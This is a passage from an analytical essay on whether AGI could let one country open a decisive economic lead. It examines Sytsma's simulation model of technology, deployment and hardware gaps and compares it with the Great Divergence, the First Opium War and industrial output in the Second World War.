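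The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3 percent growth, and that the world lacks enough of the resources it uses now to produce 30 times as much. Binder answers the first point by saying that rich countries need new ideas to grow because they can't manufacture workers, whereas an automated economy could. The second point is harder to dismiss, because his fastest estimates use today's materials and much of today's energy system. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant argued that resource shortages had never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Another replied that for most of history people had lived at the limit of what their land could support. Substitution has worked well since the Industrial Revolution, but it hasn't been tested in an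 economy that doubles every year.

Growth might also slow if people did not want much more than they had, but demand would not be a problem at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. An automated economy would also use much of its output to build more factories. Beyond that, growth would increasingly depend on what governments wanted. A government competing for military power could keep buying weapons long after its citizens had enough goods.

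## When an economic lead widens instead of closing

Fast growth makes a head start more valuable, but the follower might still catch up. Sytsma built his economic model to find out when a lead in AGI closes and when it widens. In about half of his simulations, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That result depends mostly on the assumption that better AI widens the leader's technological lead faster than the follower can close it by copying.

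### What makes an economic advantage decisive

A decisive economic advantage depends more on whether a lead is growing than on its size. A lead of 10 percent might be enough if feedback is widening it, but even a country twice as rich as its rival does not have a decisive advantage if the gap is closing. Sytsma also requires that, without a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower could restore balance in time.

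He does not claim that such an advantage would be inevitable or permanent, that it would let a country coerce others, or that an intelligence explosion is likely. He thinks political and military dominance would also depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a government would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

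### How the model works

The model tracks four gaps between two blocs. The technology gap (*T*) is the difference in how productive their AI and workers are, and the deployment gap (*D*) is the difference in how much AI they use per person. The hardware gap (*H*) covers the chips, data centers and energy that run the AI, and the capital gap (*K*) covers all other equipment. Together they determine the gap in income (*Y*), defined as output per person.

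Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader is twice as far along, 1.6 means five times and 4.6 means a hundred times. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in T = aT + β × (the smaller of D and H)

Change in D = ρT + bD − τ × (D − H, if D is larger than H)

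Change in H = μY + cH

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* determine how each gap changes if nothing else affects it. If *a* is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap about every five years. If *a* is positive, the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma always makes *b* and *c* negative, so leads in deployment and hardware shrink unless something renews them.

The other letters represent how the gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI yields experience that improves it (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds it back (τ).

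In one version of the model, investors respond to better technology at once, and the income gap equals *T* + *D*. In the other, capital adjusts slowly, so a leader with twice the follower's technology and equal deployment would have about 1.6 times the follower's income at first and twice as much once investment caught up. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the widening of the gap but does not stop it.

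### Three ways a lead can widen

The first is an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma represents by a positive *a*. Because *b* and *c* are negative, any positive *a* makes the lead widen. The widening also accelerates. The logarithm of the technology ratio doubles at regular intervals, and each doubling squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold.

A deployment flywheel can widen the lead even if technology spreads to the follower. The leader uses more AI, learns from using it, improves the technology and then uses still more. The lead widens when this loop is stronger than the two forces that close the gaps:

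βρ > ab

Suppose *a* is −0.15 and *b* is −0.20, so their product is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225, below 0.03, so the lead fades. If both are 0.20, their product is 0.04, above 0.03, so the lead widens. A small difference in how much firms learn from using AI could therefore determine whether the lead fades or widens.

The flywheel stops working this way when the leader runs short of hardware. Reinvestment can then take over, because the leader's higher income buys more hardware, which lets it use more AI, improve its technology and earn more. With fast-moving capital, the lead widens through this loop if:

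βμ > a(c + μ)

If *a* is −0.15, *c* is −0.25 and μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.03. The lead fades if β is 0.5 and widens if β is 0.7. In this case, a hardware shortage slows the leader but also protects its lead, because the follower cannot afford to expand as quickly.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

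| Number | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, the technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research knowledge becomes obsolete, and forecasts of automated AI research |
| *b*, the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| *c*, the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centers |
| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |
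| β and ρ, learning from use and use of better AI | 0 to 1 | No historical evidence |
| τ, the effect of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | No historical evidence |

The leader got a head start of 3 to 24 months in technology, deployment and hardware. At the most generous setting, the leader was about seven times as far along as the follower in each area after two years.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the lead faded, with fast and slow capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
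|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% and 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% and 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% and 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% and 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. A leader that starts level with the follower must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open such a gap in 20 years. If the two had equal populations, a leader with a hundredfold gap that spent a tenth of its output on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

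An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other runs that reached it, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

With these ranges, the loop was usually strong enough, as about 86 percent of the draws without an explosion satisfy the flywheel inequality. The flywheel was still rare because the leader usually ran short of hardware as it used more AI, and reinvestment then determined whether the lead kept growing.

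In 16 to 38 percent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, the lead counted as widening but did not reach a hundredfold. At year 20 the leader in these runs was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Two economies that started equal would reach that gap in 20 years if one grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster, a common difference between ordinary economies. A six-month head start of average strength would by itself produce a larger gap, of about 1.6-fold. So although only a fifth of the runs converged, it is misleading to say that the other four-fifths ended in dominance.

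### How much depends on assuming an explosion

Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. In the model, the lead always widens when *a* is positive, so it could fade in at most 37.5 percent of runs. We therefore cannot use the results to estimate how likely an explosion is, because the choice of range largely determined how many runs would have one.

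They do show what would happen under different beliefs about an explosion. About 78 percent of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Weighting these two figures by the chance of an explosion gives very different totals:

| Assumed chance that *a* is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5 percent |
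| 10 percent | 13 percent |
| 25 percent | 24 percent |
| 50 percent | 42 percent |
| 62.5 percent, as in the simulations | 51 percent |

Even these totals are not real probabilities, because the ranges for β and ρ are not based on evidence. But someone who thinks copying will keep pace with AI research should expect a hundredfold gap to be rare in this model.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation based on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research made progress four times as fast, it would add 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this raises productivity in the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after rivals copy it, which leaves about 0.5. He has some evidence for the first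 assumption but none for the second. If only a tenth of the gain remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and *a* would be positive in about 40 percent of draws.

The calculation also treats two different quantities as the same. It estimates how much automated research would add to the technology gap each year, but the model multiplies *a* by the existing gap. When the leader's technology is 28 percent better (*T* = 0.25), an *a* of 0.5 adds only 0.125 a year instead of the implied 0.5. At a hundredfold lead, it adds 2.3 a year. Correcting the error would make the gap grow at a constant pace instead of an ever faster one, but it would not rule out dominance, because adding 0.5 a year would still produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years.

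The model also has no upper limit on technology. If *a* were 0.3, a 28 percent technology lead would grow to a hundredfold lead in just under ten years. By year 20, the leader's technology would be more than 10^43 times as productive as the follower's, which is absurd. Davidson and Houlden's model of how fast and large a software intelligence explosion might be includes the distance to the limits of software as a parameter. If the leader reached those limits first, the follower could start to close the gap. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap could level off at a very large but finite size.

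### Evidence on the feedback

Recent research suggests that AI progress might soon become self-sustaining but probably has not done so yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for progress to sustain itself, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, though they think it has been increasing.

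Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found an explosion in 49 percent of simulations based on recent trends. In his model, AI must learn to do more research tasks and do each task with less computing power. The first improvement appears fast enough for an explosion, but the second is close to the threshold. His best estimate is that doubling cumulative research effort slightly more than doubles efficiency, but his range includes both a strong explosion and none.

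Both estimates concern whether AI progress would speed up, but *a* is positive only if the leader's progress also outruns the follower's copying and research, so neither measures it directly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's own research separately from what it learns from the leader. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. He derives the 81 percent from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time, not from measurement. Separating the two sources of progress matters because secrecy would do far more harm to a follower that mostly copies than to one with strong research of its own, yet Sytsma's single number could be the same for both.

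There is little sign so far that *a* is positive. Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the American leaders, with no steady trend in the gap. There is also some evidence against the hardware route. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. That is only about a year, though, and the process takes more than a decade in the simulations. Model scores also don't measure how much income each country earns from its hardware.

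### Trying to stop a widening lead

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. He restarted the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap from the point when the gap was fivefold, using different numbers in the model.

One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, limits the leader's access to computing power and makes it harder to turn income into more hardware. In its strong form, it cuts reinvestment and learning from use by 30 percent each, worsens hardware shortages and lowers *a* by 0.06. The other policy, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy.

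| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps averted, with an explosion | Hundredfold gaps averted, without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Sytsma's explanation is that an explosion widens the technology gap directly, while most of the measures act on hardware and deployment. The size of the policy also matters, because lowering *a* by 0.06 makes it negative only if it started below 0.06, which is true of just 12 percent of the positive values he sampled. The test therefore shows that modest denial cannot stop a strong explosion, but leaves open whether anything else could.

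The 92.8 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. It is based on only about 80 runs, and a run counted as averted if the gap was below a hundredfold at year 20, even if it was 90-fold and still growing. Also, if the follower could stop most hardware-driven leads after falling fivefold behind, those leads did not yet meet the definition of decisive economic advantage, because a policy open to the follower could still prevent the worst outcome.

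Acting earlier works better because a wide gap grows faster than a narrow one and is closer to a hundredfold. Suppose the logarithm of the income gap grows at a rate of 0.20 a year and denial lowers the rate to 0.14.

| Gap when denial begins | Years until a hundredfold gap without denial | Years with denial | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 9.5 | 13.5 | 4.1 years |
| Fivefold | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.3 years |
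| Tenfold | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 years |

Denial half as strong would cause a delay of 1.7 years if it began at a twofold gap, slightly longer than the delay from full-strength denial begun at a tenfold gap. Similarly, in Sytsma's simulations, strong denial averted about a quarter of the explosion-driven hundredfold gaps when it began early, about twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. However, the follower would have to act before it could be sure that the lead was widening, so it might pay for a policy it didn't need.

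### Whether a poorer follower could do it

In practice, richer countries usually impose this kind of denial on poorer rivals, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports to China. In Sytsma's simulation, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income has to impose it on the leader. The simulation leaves out any cost of the policy to the follower, and the leader does not retaliate or look for other suppliers.

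If the leader's income per person were five times the follower's and their populations were equal, the follower would have to spend 10 percent of its output to match a program that cost the leader 2 percent. A follower with four times the leader's population would have 80 percent of the leader's total output despite the same gap per person. China is already in roughly this position, with about four times as many people as the United States and 65 percent of its output, which means Americans produce about six times as much per person. A hundredfold gap per person would be much harder to overcome, because a country of China's relative size would then have only 4 percent of the leader's total output.

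Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, notes that countries can gain influence from "narrow but critical points of leverage" as well as from wealth. Even a poor follower could slow construction of the leader's data centers if it made an irreplaceable part for them. But strong denial assumes that the follower also makes the leader reinvest less of its income and learn less from its own use of AI, both of which would be much harder. By the time the gap was fivefold, the leader might also have used its wealth and better AI to replace foreign suppliers. The simulations show how much a given slowdown would help the follower, but they don't show that the follower could cause one.

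### Other countries and human workers

The model leaves out countries outside the two blocs. These countries could help the follower by selling it chips, lending it money or sharing their research, or they could join the leader and increase its advantage. The model also leaves out ordinary trade. A follower that bought cheap AI services from the leader would become richer, but as Sytsma notes, it might then have less reason to develop its own.

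The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so twice as much AI can always do twice as much work. This removes the weak links that lead many economists to expect slower growth. In an appendix, Sytsma allows AI and people to be imperfect substitutes and concludes that a decisive advantage remains possible, though its timing and size could change. But his claim that extra AI keeps its full effect once AI is abundant holds only if AI and people can replace each other fairly easily. If production needs both in nearly fixed proportions, additional AI eventually adds almost nothing.

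Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI labor for each worker and the follower has 4. If AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, the leader has about 20 times as much effective labor per person (101 ÷ 5). If the two kinds of labor are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the leader has only about 1.2 times as much, so a large lead in data centers would produce only a small lead in income.

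Weak links would limit the explosion route less, because in the model better technology raises the productivity of both people and AI. This holds only if progress in AI research carries over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it might not, since AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at other valuable work. The leader could then have an intelligence explosion in its data centers and still be only modestly richer than the follower.

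## What the Industrial Revolution shows about sudden economic leads

Sytsma simulated leads that widen for 20 years, but the lead that Western Europe and North America gained in the Great Divergence widened for more than a century. Starting in the 18th century, these regions became far richer than the rest of the world. Britain industrialized first, and by 1842 it could dictate trade terms to China, which had about 15 times as many people. Britain later lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany, so people who expect leads to widen and people who expect them to fade can both find support in this period.

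### Which economies pulled ahead

The economist Angus Maddison estimated how much past economies produced, adjusting for differences in prices. His figures give these approximate shares of world output, in percent:

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (with Ireland) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| China | 25 | 22 | 33 | 17 | 11 |
| India | 24 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
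| United States | under 1 | under 1 | 2 | 9 | 16 |

China and India began with large shares mainly because they had so many people. Maddison estimates that Britons already produced almost three times as much per person as the Chinese in 1820, and about eight times as much in 1900. The early figures are rough, because no government measured national output in 1500. Historians who have since compared regions of similar size in Europe and Asia date the start of the divergence to about 1700.

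The shift in manufacturing was larger. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, also in percent, and Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these figures:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
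| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

Asia's share fell partly because Asians made fewer goods per person than before. On an index that sets Britain's level in 1900 at 100, manufacturing per person fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 1 in India between 1750 and 1900, according to Bairoch's figures in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. Britain's growth shrank India's industry, because cheap British cloth drove many Indian spinners and weavers out of business.

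These gaps opened slowly. The richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950, according to *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014). To widen the gap sixfold over those 130 years, the rich countries needed to grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the poor ones. To open the hundredfold gap that Sytsma's leader often reaches within 20 years, the leader would need to grow about 26 points a year faster.

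Historians disagree about why Britain pulled ahead. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that China's richest region, the Yangzi Delta, was about as well off as England until the late 18th century. In his view, Britain then escaped a shortage of land because it had coal close to its industries and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labor by burning coal were profitable there first. On his account, British engineers later helped to end this lead by making steam engines burn less coal, which made the engines worth buying in countries where coal was expensive.

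### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

In a Forethought essay, Davidson uses Britain's example to argue that the United States could produce more than half of world output. Maddison's figures support his claim that Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1.1 percent in 1500 to 9.4 percent in 1900. But the rise took four centuries, and more than half of the proportional increase came before 1820. From 1700 to 1900, Britain's share rose a little more than threefold.

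The choice of period matters because Davidson applies the rise to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is now about one to three.

| Period of British growth | Rise in the ratio of British output to the rest of the world's | American share of world output after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1900 | 9-fold | 75 percent |
| 1700 to 1900 | 3.5-fold | 54 percent |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8-fold | 38 percent |

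Repeating Britain's rise since 1700 would therefore put the United States barely above half, the share it needs to outgrow the world without trade. The result for 1500 to 1900 is slightly higher than Davidson's 72 percent because a ninefold rise in the ratio corresponds to an eightfold rise in the share.

Maddison's figures for Britain leave out its colonies. Adding India would double Britain's share of world output in 1900 to about 18 percent, 16 times its share in 1500. But Britain conquered India, and India's own share fell under British rule, so including the empire would count conquest as growth.

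Manufacturing is better evidence for Davidson's case. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose 12-fold in 130 years, from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880. This may be the more relevant precedent if AI mainly increases industrial output. But even at its peak, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, so it became the leading power without producing nearly as much as the rest of the world combined.

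### How Britain defeated China

The First Opium War shows how an industrial lead could give one country power over another. In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had brought to Canton. Britain responded by sending a fleet with about 4,000 soldiers, and later increased the force to more than 10,000. China's Qing dynasty had about 800,000 soldiers on its rolls, but had scattered them across the country and could not move them quickly.

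Steamships let the British choose where to fight. By the end of the war they had 48 naval vessels on the coast, including troop and supply ships, and 14 were steamers. The best known was the *Nemesis*, which the shipbuilder John Laird had built as an experiment. Royal Museums Greenwich describes it as the first fully iron warship. It could enter shallow rivers where large warships would run aground. In January 1841 the *Nemesis* and boats from four other ships destroyed Chinese war junks near the forts that guarded the river to Canton.

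Steamers could also tow sailing warships against the wind and current, which let the British take a large fleet up the Yangtze in 1842. In July they captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river, cutting the main route for southern grain to Beijing. The British force had 34 killed and 107 wounded in the battle, according to the National Army Museum. The British then threatened Nanjing, and the Chinese government asked for peace.

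British guns were also better. Many Chinese soldiers still carried matchlocks, bows or spears, and the cannon in their forts were hard to aim at moving ships. Disease was a greater danger to the British than Chinese weapons were. One regiment arrived from India with about 930 men. By the end of 1840, it had lost 240 to disease and had 110 fit for duty.

The Victorian Web puts iron and steam at the core of Britain's military superiority, but money mattered too. The British government collected about £50 million a year, roughly three to four times the Qing government's recorded revenue. It could also borrow cheaply, and the East India Company supplied ships and soldiers from India. In July 1842 the government owed the Company £572,000 for its share of the war, about 1 percent of a year's revenue. The Treaty of Nanking, which ended the war that August, made China pay 21 million silver dollars,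 including 12 million toward Britain's war costs.

The treaty also opened five ports to British merchants and gave Britain Hong Kong Island. These gains were limited compared with conquering a country, and Britain fought a second war from 1856 to 1860 partly because they had not improved trade as much as it wanted. But Britain and other Western powers expanded such "unequal treaties" and maintained them for almost a century, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures.

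When Britain won the First Opium War in 1842, China probably still manufactured more goods than Britain did. In Bairoch's estimates, the two countries' shares of world manufacturing did not become equal until about 1860. Britain's advantage was that it could make things China could not, and could pay to use them on the other side of the world. The war is therefore better evidence for the power of a technological lead than for dominance through greater output.

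### Where industrial tools did not bring control

The historian Daniel Headrick argues in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that inventions such as river steamers, quinine and fast-firing rifles made conquest much cheaper. Quinine, for example, allowed Europeans to survive malaria in Africa, where disease had killed many earlier expeditions. European governments were much more willing to acquire an empire when doing so required only a few ships and soldiers.

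In *Power over Peoples* (2010), Headrick also describes where the same countries failed. Steamships gave Britain control of coasts and rivers but were useless in the mountains of Afghanistan. In January 1842, seven months before the victory over China, Afghan fighters destroyed a British force retreating from Kabul. About 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 civilians had set out, and very few escaped. Britain was equally industrialized in both wars, but it could not get its most useful machines to Kabul.

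Opponents could also buy the new weapons. Ethiopia had almost no modern industry, but it imported large numbers of modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Weapons can therefore spread faster than the ability to make them, and a country that lags in industry may need only enough of them to make it not worth conquering.

Even in China, where Britain could make the Qing government open ports, it could not have run the country's trade without local merchants. Saylor Academy's *The First Opium War* describes how foreign traders in the treaty ports worked with many Chinese merchants and reached deep into the interior.

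### How Britain lost its lead

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign countries, and in 1774 it began to ban exports of textile machinery. It ended the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the ban on machinery in 1843.

The bans failed largely because workers carried the designs in their heads. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, concealed his trade and sailed to the United States. By the end of 1790 he had built working copies of the machines in Rhode Island. Another English mechanic, William Cockerill, began making textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm later became one of Europe's largest machine makers. By 1860 Belgium ranked second in Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, though its score of 28 was still far below Britain's 64.

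British businesses also disagreed about the bans. Cotton manufacturers wanted to keep machinery from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell it abroad. American AI and chip companies that want foreign customers similarly press for looser export controls today.

Britain's share of world manufacturing kept rising until about 1880, almost 40 years after Parliament gave up on its failed bans. Followers needed time to train workers, build railways and raise money. The United States overtook Britain before 1900, mostly because it was larger. In 1900 it made 28 percent more goods than Britain in total but 31 percent fewer per person. By 1913 it also led per person, with 126 on Bairoch's index to Britain's 115 and Germany's 85. Prados de la Escosura, who compares incomes at each period's own prices, finds that Americans took the lead in income earlier than other estimates suggest.

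Britain lost its lead without becoming poorer, since its manufacturing output per person was still rising. Besides copying Britain, Germany and the United States moved ahead in newer industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment. On Ding's account, the Americans were also better at spreading machine tools through the rest of their economy.

China and India took much longer to catch up. Bénétrix finds that between 1920 and 1990, less industrialized countries generally increased manufacturing per person faster than more industrialized ones, and caught up fastest from 1950 to 1973. One reason for the delay was that China and India could not freely use tariffs to protect new industries, as the United States and Germany did. Treaties held Chinese import duties to about 5 percent, and Britain controlled India's trade policy. Britain's early military victories therefore helped it keep some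 followers from responding. Tariff limits don't fully explain the delay, though, because similar treaties restricted Japan and it industrialized anyway.

India's railways complicate Davidson's argument that technology would spread because much of the production would be abroad. By 1900, British companies had built one of the world's largest railway networks in India, but they imported most of the locomotives, and India's share of world manufacturing kept falling. Robots in a foreign country might likewise do little to help that country catch up if the leader owned them and supplied the parts that were hardest to make.

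### The White House's "second Great Divergence"

In January 2026 President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI could cause another divergence. Its paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), collects estimates of how much AI might increase GDP, which range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. The upper end of that range mixes a cumulative increase with an annual growth rate. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements, estimate that AI could make the American economy 20 to 45 percent larger after ten years. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that growth could reach 45 percent a year if machines could do all human work.

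To see whether these gains could produce a divergence, suppose each applied only to the United States, which starts with a quarter of world output, while output elsewhere stayed the same.

| Estimate | Gain in output after ten years | American share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6 percent | 25 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | 7 percent | 26 percent |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45 percent | 29 to 33 percent |
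| Hanson | about 41-fold | 93 percent |

Only Hanson's figure implies a divergence as large as the first one within a decade. But that figure is for AGI, which the Council says is generally outside the scope of its analysis. The report therefore raises the possibility of a second Great Divergence without estimating the effects of the case most likely to cause one.

The Council also says that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025 and that this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. That conclusion is weak because spending on data centers counts toward GDP while companies are building them, whether or not AI later makes workers more productive.

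The Council ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. The American lead is largest in infrastructure. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. The lead is much smaller in models. The Council cites a Microsoft report that found the best model from Israel, which ranked last of seven countries, was only 11 months behind the best American one. AI is also widely used outside the United States, whereas India in 1850 had no comparable access to British machinery. The United States accounted for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries for half of all use of generative AI in 2024.

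A later version, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, published in April, again leaves AGI aside. Both versions end by describing what Trump is already doing to keep the United States ahead, such as cutting regulation and speeding up infrastructure construction. Neither says how large a lead those policies would produce or how long it would last.

### How well the comparison fits AI

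Britain's output doubled about every 34 years between 1820 and 1870, which is very slow by the standards of AI forecasts. If output doubled every year, as Binder thinks it might in an automated economy, that half-century of growth would take less than 18 months. A gap that once took generations to open could appear within a single presidential term. We cannot learn from the 19th century whether copying would speed up as much, because people did both the inventing and the copying.

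Modern China manufactures more than any other country, trains millions of engineers and has AI models only months behind the best American ones. In these respects it is less like Qing China than like Germany or the United States in the 1870s, which had the skills and institutions to adopt British methods and improve on them. This comparison supports the view that leads fade, unless AI makes human skills and institutions much less important.

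Nuclear weapons make the Opium War an even poorer guide to a conflict between today's great powers. The Qing government had no way to attack London, so Britain could capture Chinese cities at little risk to its own. If the United States or China tried to capture the other's cities today, it would risk nuclear retaliation, however large its economic lead.

The precedent better fits countries that have neither much industry nor nuclear weapons. They might adopt AI years after the leader and could be too weak to refuse its terms. Coefficient Giving modeled such a delay. In its central scenario, average incomes in the developing world end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

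## Industrial capacity and victory in past wars

Britain defeated China in 1842 with weapons that China could not make, although China probably still manufactured more goods than Britain. The Second World War is a better test of whether the side that produces more wins, since both sides had modern industry. The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known version of that claim in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), writing that in long wars between coalitions of great powers, "victory has repeatedly gone to the side with the more flourishing productive base". He was claiming a strong correlation rather than a law, since he allowed that geography, morale, alliances and skill in battle also matter.

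### Output and weapons in the Second World War

In *The economics of World War II*, Harrison (1998) compared the output of the great powers on each side. The table gives his figures in billions of 1990 dollars. The Allied figures include the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, although neither was at war with Germany until 1941.

| | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
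|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied output | 1,629 | 1,721 | 1,757 | 1,798 | 1,862 | 2,064 | 2,325 | 2,342 |
| Axis output | 686 | 747 | 835 | 911 | 903 | 895 | 748 | 466 |
| Axis output as a share of Allied output | 42% | 43% | 48% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 32% | 20% |

The Allies also built far more weapons. Harrison gives these totals for 1942 to 1944:

| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft | Major naval vessels |
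|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86,000 | 153,100 | 6,755 |
| Soviet Union | 77,500 | 84,800 | 55 |
| Britain | 20,700 | 61,600 | 651 |
| Germany | 35,200 | 65,000 | 703 (submarines only) |
| Japan | 2,400 | 40,700 | 438 |
| Italy | 2,000 | 8,900 | 218 |

Over those three years, the Allied economies were about 2.5 times as large as the Axis economies, and the Allies made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft and 4.7 times as many tanks. Kennedy's claim therefore fits the war as a whole but fits some pairs of countries badly.

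In 1943 the Soviet economy was less than three-quarters the size of Germany's, yet it produced more than twice as many tanks and about 50 percent more combat aircraft. Soviet factories made a few standard designs in huge numbers, while German firms relied on craft methods and kept improving their products until 1942 or 1943. The Soviet Union also spent little on ships and received aid from its allies. This aid included 363,000 trucks, according to *World War Two* (Overy, 2011).

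In 1938 China's economy was almost twice the size of Japan's, but the country had nearly six times as many people to support. If each person needed $500 worth of goods a year to live, China had about $114 billion left for everything else and Japan had about $133 billion. Harrison adds that poor farming countries tended to collapse under attack. Once their factories switched to making weapons, they had little to sell to peasants, who then sent less food to the towns.

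### Why Germany won at first

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the usual counterexample to Kennedy. But by Harrison's figures, Britain and France, excluding their empires, together produced only about 18 percent more than Germany and Austria in 1939. Better strategy and better-led troops could overcome a gap that small.

Germany's victories then changed the economic balance. In 1941 Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France together produced about twice as much as Britain. Germany could not use all of this output, but it extracted 30 to 40 percent of what France, the Netherlands and Norway produced during the war. Britain held out partly because it could still trade. The historian David Edgerton points out in CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* that imported food freed British workers for the arms industry and the forces. Britain made more tanks than Germany in both 1941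 and 1942.

Harrison concludes that military skill mattered more than economics until about the end of 1941, after which economics decided the war. A richer coalition could lose if it did not survive long enough to use its wealth. The United States had by far the largest economy, but it had hardly begun to arm when France fell. Multiplying Harrison's output figures by the share of output each country spent on its military gives a rough comparison of its military spending with Germany's.

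| | American output as a multiple of Germany's | American military share of output | German military share of output | American military spending as a multiple of Germany's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
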